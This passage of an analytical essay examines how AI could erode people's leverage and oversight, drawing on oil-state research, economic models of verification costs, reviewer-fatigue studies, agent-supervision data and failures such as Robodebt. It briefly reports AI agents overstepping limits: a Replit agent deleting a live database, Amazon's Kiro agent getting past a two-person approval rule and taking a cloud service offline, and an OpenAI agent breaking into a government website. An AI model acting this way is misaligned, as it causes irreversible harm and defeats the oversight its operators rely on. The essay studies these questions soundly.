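| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 4.5 |
| Tax from profits | 12 | 142.5 |
| Payments to households | 0 | 100 |
| Household income after tax, leaving out dividends | 42 | 110.5 |
| Wage tax as a share of revenue | 60% | 3% |

Households are more than twice as well off. But if a later government halves their payments, they have little to withhold, because a general strike would now directly cut its revenue by only 3%. The companies that pay the other 97% can make a much more serious threat. Redistribution has solved the income problem by making people depend on the state's goodwill at a time when the state needs them less.

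Other remedies can lead to similar trouble. A government that regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens from manipulation gains power over what they may say and hear. Giving citizens more direct control of the government could restrain it, but would also make it more vulnerable to anyone who can manipulate them. These risks don't make redistribution a mistake. Without it, the households in the example would have an after-tax income of 10.5 instead of 110.5, and no more leverage. But a payment scheme does need protection from the government that runs it.

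### A partial test in states that live on oil

Nobody has seen a society that doesn't need its people, which makes it hard to judge how much implicit influence matters. Political scientists have studied a partial case, the rentier state, which gets much of its income from a source other than its citizens' work, usually oil. If the need for taxpayers restrains rulers, rulers with oil money should find it easier to ignore their citizens.

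Ross (2015) reviewed this literature in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and found strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. Between 1960 and 2008, no dictatorship with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. A statistical summary of 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. The usual explanation is that oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low and spending high, so fewer people demand a say in how the government spends its money.

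An experiment with 1,863 villagers in the Blora district of Indonesia supports this explanation on a small scale. Laura Paler (2013) found that a "taxation" treatment led villagers to monitor public officials more closely, but a "windfall" treatment did not. The evidence comparing whole countries is weaker. Ross calls the correlations behind the tax explanation somewhat fragile, and oil could also protect rulers in other ways, for example by paying for a loyal army or by making office more worth fighting to keep.

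Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the idea that reliance on natural resources leads to dictatorship. They argued that lasting differences between countries could explain both oil dependence and dictatorship, so they followed each country over time, using data from as early as 1800. They found that growing reliance on resources was not associated with authoritarianism, and many of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

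Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data and found that the relationship changed around 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign oil companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and began to receive the profits themselves. From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. Lall later reached the same conclusion using a different method for handling missing data.

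The timing fits the argument about leverage, because oil in the ground made little difference until governments received the money. It also suggests that AI's effect on states could depend on who collects the profits. A government that owned the AI systems would resemble an oil state after nationalisation, while one that taxed a few private AI companies would depend on those companies rather than on the public.

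Researchers still disagree on the broader question of whether a political resource curse exists. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, wrote that the field was perhaps further from consensus than it had been a decade or more earlier. Swenson and Schmoll, in *External Actors and the Political Resource Curse*, agree that there is no consensus, but see substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

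Evidence that oil destroys existing democracies is much more mixed. Some studies in Ross's review found that oil made them more stable, others found no such effect, and a few found that it stabilised rich democracies with strong institutions while weakening poorer ones. Norway, the standard counterexample, had a well-established democracy before it found oil, and *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) describes such countries as immune to the curse. But Norwegians also kept working and paying substantial taxes, so their government still needed them after it gained oil money.

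Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966. ISS Africa's *Turning diamonds into development* says good governance helped it use diamond wealth to reach upper-middle-income status, which it has held for nearly two decades. The article says independent courts and transparent contracts and budgets are essential to guard against capture by an elite. But Botswana is a less direct counterexample than it seems, because Ross found that petroleum was the only resource consistently linked to less democracy, and diamond prices were far steadier than oil prices during much of Botswana's growth. The same party also governed from independence until voters removed it in 2024.

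Political failures in a country with a resource windfall aren't always caused by the windfall. In Guyana, where ExxonMobil found vast offshore oil deposits in 2015, the ruling party delayed elections and then refused for five months to accept defeat, but the crisis began before oil production did. Swenson and Schmoll, who interviewed politicians, diplomats and local experts, blame winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided society and the main parties' weak commitment to democracy. A future crisis in a heavily automated country could likewise have older causes than AI.

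The oil evidence therefore supports part of the second claim. Rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes seem able to resist demands for democracy for longer, while strong institutions that predate the oil money can survive it. Both findings come from states that still needed human soldiers, police and officials. AI could remove those needs as well, and we can't tell from oil states whether a democracy like Norway's would survive that.

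### Owners and voters with loyal AI agents

Perhaps people don't need to be useful workers to keep their influence. They could own shares in the companies that replaced them, vote for governments that protected their interests, and have AI agents bargain and keep watch for them. Retired people in rich democracies already do some of this. Most no longer earn wages, many live largely on state payments, and politicians are very reluctant to cut them. If this reply is right, the third claim fails at its most important point, because explicit influence could survive the loss of implicit influence.

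Owning capital would help. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay rich this way, but expect their relative influence to shrink. Suppose capital earns 10% a year and the economy also grows by 10%. A family that spends three percentage points of its return and reinvests seven will be 5.4 times as rich after 25 years, but its share of the economy will have halved. Owners who spend less of their returns will gain share, and these could be very rich people or companies that reinvest everything. People who own no capital at the start would not have even a shrinking share.

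Kulveit and colleagues also cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital is not enough to keep power during rapid technological change. English landowners began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many of their families stayed comfortable for generations, so the case is better evidence for relative than absolute disempowerment.

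Voting doesn't depend on wealth, and it can redirect wealth. The pensioners' success is encouraging, but they have the support of workers, who have parents and expect to retire, and whom the government needs. A whole population living on state payments would have no such allies. It would still have the vote, but whether that was enough would depend on whether officials and security forces continued to honour election results.

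Loyal AI agents might make both ownership and voting more effective. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose developing AI delegates that could represent people faithfully and keep pace with automated institutions. An agent could read a 900-page bill overnight and tell a tenant which clause would raise her rent, but she would still need some way to stop the increase. Her agent would also face the agents of landlords and ministries, who could probably afford more computing power. It would be loyal to her only as long as its supplier, or whoever could give that company orders, allowed it to be.

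Shares, votes and agents all depend on institutions that enforce people's rights. Today those institutions consist of people, some of whom would refuse an order to ignore a court or cancel an election. An AI police force trained to refuse unlawful orders could preserve some of that restraint, and might refuse more reliably than human officers. But somebody would have to choose that training and prevent a later government from changing it.

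The reply therefore shows that people can lose work without losing influence, but not that they will keep their influence by default. Norway's experience suggests that timing matters, because its people had secure political rights before the oil money arrived. Citizens who want to keep their rights after their work is no longer needed would likewise do better to secure those rights while governments and companies still depend on that work.

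### Disempowerment, collapse and recovery

The last of the six claims covers both relative and absolute disempowerment. In the worst outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop maintaining the infrastructure that people need because other customers pay more. Food and housing could become unaffordable even if entertainment were almost free. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to human extinction. Absolute disempowerment requires more assumptions than relative disempowerment, above all that people would lose the legal claims and public support that could protect their small share of a very large economy.

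Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller AI-driven disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In an illustrative scenario set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, unemployment and violations of rights have already damaged trust and stability. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, markets crash, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires neither a trigger nor a collapse. The economy could be growing and the government efficient while people were losing control of both. A regulator looking for signs of fragility might therefore catch Kasirzadeh's danger early and miss theirs completely. Kasirzadeh also considers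 the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected. That explains why a collapse could spread everywhere, but it doesn't explain why survivors could never rebuild.

The mechanisms Kulveit and colleagues describe explain how people could lose leverage, but leave open whether they could regain it. Oil states offer some evidence on that question. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell after the peak, while pro-democracy protests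 became more common and elections more competitive. The countries remained much less democratic than those without oil, and another event that coincided with the peak could explain part of the change.

Citizens of these countries did not lose their leverage permanently. But oil fields run down, while AI systems that could maintain and improve themselves might produce income indefinitely. The citizens of oil states also kept their skills, and their rulers still relied on human soldiers. Anyone arguing that people could not regain influence lost to AI would have to explain why governments and companies would never need them again, or why being needed would no longer give them influence.

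## Are people leaving the loop, and what pushes them out?

Thousands of separate firms and offices decide how much work to hand over to AI and how carefully to check it, whereas an oil boom makes a single government less dependent on its citizens. Several pressures push these firms and offices towards handing over more and checking less.

### Why competition rewards less checking

Suppose an AI agent can prepare a pension statement for $2, and an expert who catches every mistake charges another $50 to check it. One unchecked statement in twenty contains a mistake that does $2,000 of damage. The firm eventually pays $200 of this, and the pensioner, who may not notice for years, loses the rest. An unchecked statement then costs the firm $12 on average (the $2 plus a one-in-twenty chance of paying $200), while a checked one costs $52. If we include the pensioners' losses, an unchecked statement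 costs $102 on average, so the check is well worth its price.

A firm that does the check has to charge at least $52, while a rival that skips it can charge $20 and still make a profit. Customers see the prices but not the mistakes, so firms that check lose business until they stop checking too. A firm that brought the check back alone would lose business again. If courts made firms pay more than half of the damage, checking would become cheaper than skipping the check, and competition would favor the firms that do it.

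Some companies require their staff to use AI. According to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), Shopify expects all its staff to use AI well, and Coinbase fired engineers who had not adopted it. A few firms go further and forbid human review of code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Such rules are evidence of what managers want, but they don't establish that competition forced managers to adopt them, since some may simply think the tools are good.

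### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic model in which AI makes work cheap faster than people can make checking cheap. They line up all tasks from the easiest to automate (i = 0) to the hardest (i = 1). The cost of having AI do task i is

c_A(i) = i / K_C

where K_C combines computing power with the knowledge that AI can draw on. The cost of having a person verify the result is

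c_H(i) = w · t_fb(i) / S_nm

Here w is the wage, t_fb(i) is the time until the truth about the result comes out, and S_nm is the stock of human experience. Experience lowers the cost of checking because a seasoned expert can often judge a result without waiting for it to play out. The delay in feedback distance raises the cost because whoever vouched for the result stays responsible for it in the meantime.

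AI takes over a task when c_A is below the wage. People can afford to verify a task when c_H is below a budget B, the most anyone will pay for the check. Catalini and colleagues call the share of tasks that meet the first condition m_A and the share that meet the second m_H. The *measurability gap* is m_A − m_H.

For example, suppose the wage is 1, the budget is 0.5, experience is 10, and results take longer to emerge on harder tasks, so that t_fb(i) = 10i. People can then afford to check the easier half of all tasks.

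| | AI can do affordably (m_A) | People can check affordably (m_H) | Gap | Automated but too costly to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first (K_C = 0.4) | 40% | 50% | −10 points | 0% |
| K_C doubles to 0.8 | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 30% |
| Experience then falls to 8 | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 40% |

Between the first row and the last, computing got cheaper and some experienced people retired without replacements, but nobody became careless. In the model, firms may deploy AI on the last 40% of tasks anyway because, like the pension firm that skips its check, they keep the savings while other people bear much of the risk.

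The size of the gap can be misleading. If AI can do half of all tasks and people can afford to check only the other half, the gap is zero even though none of the automated work can be checked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the danger comes from the tasks in the table's last column. They did not estimate the model's quantities from data, so the model explains how a gap could open but is not evidence that one has.

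Evidence on where AI improves fastest is partly reassuring. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically, so developers can train models on huge numbers of scored attempts. If AI keeps mastering easily checked tasks first, the unchecked share will grow more slowly than in the example. But a program can pass every test and still do something its users never wanted. A second AI can look for such problems at little cost, though Catalini and colleagues warn that it may miss the same problems as the first.

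### How approval becomes a habit

Paying someone to check answers doesn't guarantee that they really check them. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct answers in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and so looks less carefully. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

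At those rates, people reviewing 10,000 AI decisions would miss 350 mistakes if the AI were wrong half the time, and 30 if it were wrong 1% of the time. The better AI still leaves fewer mistakes, so the rates aren't a reason to use a worse one. But an organisation that measured its reviewers when the AI was poor will overestimate the share of mistakes they catch once it improves. The rates may differ for people who read case files for years rather than search pictures for an hour, since boredom may be worse but the stakes can keep them alert.

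Reviewers' incentives can change too. Catalini and colleagues cite a model by Susan Athey and others (2020), in which workers who expect the AI to make the decision put less effort into finding information it lacks. An organisation can then do better by leaving the decision with workers, even if the AI predicts outcomes more accurately.

The volume of AI output also pushes people out of the loop. In *Level Up!*, developers describe fatigue that leads them to review AI-written code superficially or skip the review. Those who had adopted AI review tools reported about as much trouble keeping up as those who had not. These findings come from a survey of developers' experiences, which did not measure how many faults they missed.

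### When a human partner stops helping

Chess is the standard example of a task in which removing the person improves the result. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which players could consult computers. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two amateurs using ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters, because the amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust in which position. Chess programs have since improved so much that a person who overrules one usually chooses a worse move.

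A human partner can catch nearly all of a program's mistakes and still make the results worse. Suppose the program makes ten bad moves in 10,000, and the partner catches nine of them but also replaces 1% of the good moves with bad ones. Together they make about 101 bad moves. To help, the partner would have to spoil fewer than one good move in a thousand.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) found a similar pattern when they combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Teams tended to gain when the people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI alone was better. They did worse on making decisions than on creating things such as text. Most of the AI in these experiments was much weaker than today's.

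A chess game has a fixed aim and an undisputed result, so players could discover that human partners had become a handicap. A caseworker in the benefits office makes decisions but also has a view on what the office is for. An agency that compared human and AI decisions against its own targets could correctly find that the AI scored better. If it then removed its staff, it could lose the people most likely to object to those targets.

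### How long AI can work without a person

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. In January, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. By November, the doubling time was about 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

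These figures track a possible delay in human feedback, because AI that can finish longer tasks can do more work between human checks. They don't show that people actually leave AI unchecked for that long, and a model that fails half the time is poorly suited to working that way.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but one plausible kind of error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that size, a measured horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Models are weaker on tasks where success is hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports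 that METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful.

Horizons look much shorter in ordinary work than on benchmarks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, which would put its in-house horizon somewhere near that range. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used a stricter measure, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave him almost 27 hours for the best models in September, while OpenAI's own data implied about 12 minutes and Google's about 9. Naam discusses several objections to this comparison, including that some of the in-house tasks may have been impossible. Even so, a gap of more than a hundredfold suggests that benchmark results are a bad guide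 to how long companies can leave AI alone.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company also keep the larger decisions: they set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. How much control this gives them depends on how much they rely on the agents for information about the results.

Outsiders know even less. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access to internal evidence, then redacted most of what they had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. In this case, competition directly reduced the information available to the public. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers roughly what was missing.

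### How closely users watch their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how customers supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent, by measuring how long it worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only about one stretch in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived.

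Newer users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic suggests that they had stopped approving every step and begun to watch for trouble instead, which could be better supervision. We can't tell from these figures alone, because if experienced users' stretches were more than 1.8 times as long as beginners', they interrupted less often per minute of work. The figures also compare people with different amounts of experience during the same period, so they don't establish that supervision in general is loosening.

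Claude Code itself helped keep people involved. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. These questions help when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but not when it makes a mistake confidently.

The researchers also examined almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. They estimated that 73% of the actions had a person in the loop in some way, and that only 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, so people were least involved where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see what happened outside its own system, so a customer's staff may have reviewed work that looked unsupervised. A person counted as in the loop may also have clicked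 "approve" without reading.

These data show how often people look, but little about whether they understood what they saw and nothing about results that appear after the session ends. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where a broken program often fails within minutes.

### More code than people can review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. A study by He and colleagues analysed 196,212 changes by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. Output per developer reached the target in the tenth month, by which time about 90% of changes involved AI.

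Total volume grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. Combining the shares with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of what happened for every 100 changes in early 2025:

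| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Commented on by a person | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by nobody | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed far more code than before, but the amount that no person reviewed still grew ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is the clearest evidence so far of people leaving a loop. Feedback grew more distant in two ways, as the company replaced some human reviews with automated ones and the remaining human reviews carried less information. The metric that management had chosen as its target showed only the success and missed these changes.

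He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, nor did they make unusually many repairs in the two weeks after AI-written changes. Perhaps much of the old reviewing had achieved little. But these measures catch problems that appear quickly, and code that is hard to maintain, or a security hole that nobody has yet exploited, could take years to show up. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, which makes it a more favourable case for AI than a typical company.

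Google's figures suggest that people are still involved in most of its code changes. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code in October 2026, but about 88% of changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That could mean anything from rewriting half a program to typing one sentence of instructions, so the figure is little evidence of how closely people checked the changes. It is also a single measurement that Google made of its own work. The remaining 12% would be more informative if Google published the same figure every few months.

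### Borrowed authority

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when supervision fails. The researchers drew 695 incidents from two public databases, all cases in which something went wrong between an AI system and the people using or encountering it. They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and divided them by whether a person took part in each step or the system worked alone between check-ins. All 12 kinds occurred in both groups, but the groups differed in how far the harm spread and whether anyone could stop or undo it.

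In 2023, a journalist spent two hours with a Bing chatbot that declared its love for him, and he could have closed the window at any time. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's live database, and he found out only afterward. The same year, Amazon's Kiro agent was assigned to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's high-level access and got past a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It then took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, cutting off people who had never dealt with the agent.

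In the Kiro case, the company had given the engineer that access assuming a person would use it. The agent got the same access but lacked the engineer's caution and didn't have to persuade a colleague to agree. Agents can gain authority this way through a series of sensible permissions. An employee might let an agent read her email, then send it, then approve small invoices, until the agent can commit the firm to a contract even though nobody decided it should be able to.

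We can't tell from these incidents how common such failures are, because nobody knows how many agents were running without trouble. Newspapers also cover some kinds of incidents more than others. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of the records their search had passed over and found that 8.2% belonged in the study. If that rate holds for the rest, they missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the true total. None of the missed incidents in the sample needed a new category, so the list of failure types may still be fairly complete.

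### Personal judgment and workers' pay

People can also hand over judgment to AI in their private lives. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and colleagues looked for this in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They had Claude flag conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In some, the assistant confirmed users' theories that other people were persecuting them. In others, it wrote entire messages to users' partners, which the users seemed to send unchanged.

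About one conversation in 1,300 showed severe potential for distorted beliefs (roughly 1,150 conversations in the sample), one in 2,100 for distorted value judgments (roughly 700), and one in 6,000 for distorted actions (roughly 250). Milder forms appeared in about one in 50 to one in 70 conversations. The rates seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who was using Claude could explain that.

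Users rated the flagged conversations more highly than others. When there were signs that users had acted on the assistant's value judgments or messages, ratings fell below normal, and some users expressed regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly. So a thumbs-up, the quickest feedback an AI company gets, can be misleading, and the people who could correct it may not know that anything is wrong. The study measured potential for harm using only the text of conversations with one company's product, and could not track what happened to users afterwards.

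The US labour share tracks people's implicit influence, not how well they see results. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The figure is lower than the 60% Kulveit and colleagues use, mainly because it excludes the earnings of the self-employed and divides pay by a broader total.

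The record low in employees' share of the country's income fits their prediction, but it is weak evidence that AI is the cause. The share had already been falling slowly for decades, and economists have also blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of very large companies. Employees still receive about half of the country's income, so the economy still depends heavily on their work.

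### Will liability and unreliability keep people in control?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect organisations to resist much of this pressure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies have to reorganise their work around it. They expect companies to be most cautious where mistakes are most expensive. An AI system that nobody controls properly will make costly errors, lose customers and attract lawsuits, so companies have their own reasons to keep people in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. People can do this without approving every action, for example by restricting what a system can access, auditing its work and building in automatic cut-offs.

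Self-driving cars are one of their examples of how cutting corners on safety can hurt a business. Cruise lost its permit to run driverless cars in California in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, later closed the robotaxi business. Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded.

In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified how far their argument goes in a joint essay with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress becomes explosive. Both sides agreed that AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical infrastructure, and that an AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Kapoor said in November 2026 that he was not surprised to see models fall short on METR's open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reported.

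Much of the data fits their view. Most agent actions in Anthropic's sample involved a person, and very few were irreversible. People took part in most of Google's code changes, and companies were letting AI work alone on far shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest it could handle. If competition overrode every other concern, these numbers should be worse by now.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the software company that He and colleagues studied. The company let the unreviewed share of its code triple in little over a year, and nothing it measured gave it a reason to stop. This may have done no harm, in which case its managers were right to save their reviewers' time, or it may have done damage that had yet to appear and that they had no way of knowing about.

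Liability also gives a company a reason to make its system reliable, which is not the same as keeping a person in the loop. Waymo responded to the danger of accidents by building a car without a driver. If AI becomes more reliable than the people checking it, as happened in chess, the fear of lawsuits could lead companies to remove those people.

Liability needs feedback to work. A road accident has a victim, a time and a place, and the company hears about it the same day, but the pensioner with the wrong statement may never learn that she has a case. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore weakest where feedback distance is already long. A law that made it easier to trace slow, scattered harm and claim compensation for it would extend their argument to more of the economy.

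No published data series measures feedback distance directly. Measuring it would require recording when each mistake happened, when somebody with the authority to fix it found out, and when they fixed it. Two companies could each leave 32% of their code unreviewed and still take very different amounts of time to find and fix mistakes, because one has customers who complain within the hour and the other sells software that nobody will test until an emergency.

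## What happened when automated decisions went wrong out of sight?

For five serious failures since 2010, courts, official inquiries and journalists have worked out, at least in part, how long it took before someone who could fix the mistake learned of it. In two of them, one in Australia's welfare system and one on the US financial markets, the software mostly followed fixed rules. In the third, the Dutch tax authority used a simple form of machine learning to help choose which parents to investigate. The other two involved modern AI. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the US military was using an AI targeting system when its missiles hit an Iranian school.

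### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Its pilot began in April 2015, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry that reported in 2023. Staff at the Department of Human Services had previously checked suspicious cases with employers. Robodebt instead relied on "income averaging", which divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. If that figure was more than the person had reported, the department asked for an explanation, and people who couldn't find payslips from years earlier often ended up with a debt.

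Suppose a student received benefits for the first half of a year, when she earned nothing, then worked for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each, and reported it all correctly. Averaging her A$26,000 over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. This method takes only a division and a comparison, with no AI, and it goes wrong for almost anyone with irregular work. Automation let the department use it far more often. The number of checks rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week, according to a 2017 Senate inquiry.

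In November 2014, before the pilot began, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. The royal commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to the department running the scheme at the time.

People who received false debts could see the mistake immediately, and by the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. Tribunals also struck down many debts based on averaging. But neither these rulings nor several inquiries by oversight agencies ended the scheme, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, and the department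 didn't appeal to the level where decisions would have been public. Each ruling therefore corrected one person's debt and left the method in place.

The department could also settle a lawsuit by dropping the debt. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt to zero, which left the court little to decide. Victoria Legal Aid lawyers then brought a second case for Deanna Amato and continued it after the department had dropped nearly all of her debt. In September, the government's top lawyer advised that the scheme had no proper legal basis. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. Eight days after announcing this change, it agreed to Federal Court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid.

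Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. About 381,000 of them had together paid more than A$750 million, according to The New Daily (2023), and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. The scheme also failed to save the government money. InQld (2023) reports that it saved A$406 million of a planned A$4.7 billion and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The money could be refunded, but the commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

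### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it scored new applications for the risk of error or fraud, using a model trained on past ones. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, and Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no explanation of why a score was high. The model's inputs included whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

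The model selected whom to examine, but most of the harm came from people and laws. Officials applied an all-or-nothing rule: a parent who had received €12,000 and couldn't prove she had paid €200 of her own share might have to return all of it. Investigators also stopped payments to entire groups of parents because they suspected a childminding agency of fraud. In the best-known case, which began in 2014, they cut off about 300 families without needing an algorithm.

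Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, wrote in a March 2017 memo that the authority had treated these families unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and parliament didn't see it until 2020. The national ombudsman criticised the authority publicly in August 2017. After that, a lawyer for the parents, two members of parliament and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL gradually uncovered the story. Some parents who asked for their own files received pages of blacked-out text.

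The courts were part of the problem for most of this time. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, until October 2019. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee's report, described what had happened, and the government resigned a month later.

The authorities have since recognised around 40,000 parents as victims. Many had lost homes, jobs or marriages, which compensation can't restore. Statistics Netherlands also reported that the authorities had placed more than 1,600 children of affected parents outside their homes, though its later analysis found no sign that the scandal had made such placements more likely.

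### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in under an hour. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, jointly published the main official account that September. At 2:32 p.m. on the day of the crash, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

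Trading volume was a poor measure of how many willing buyers there were. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, began trading the same contracts back and forth with each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The extra volume made the selling program speed up, which pushed prices down further and produced still more volume.

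At 2:45 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and by about 3:00 most shares were again trading at sensible prices. No official had to work out what was wrong first. Anyone watching could tell that shares in a large, healthy company were worth more than one cent, and traders could make money by buying them, which also helped correct the price.

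The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those just before the crash. A sale at half price didn't qualify, so the investor bore the loss. Explaining the crash took far longer than cancelling the trades. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a trader near London with placing large orders that day that he never intended to fill. He pleaded guilty the next year, but researchers still disagree about how much he or the selling program contributed.

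### The Medicare portal

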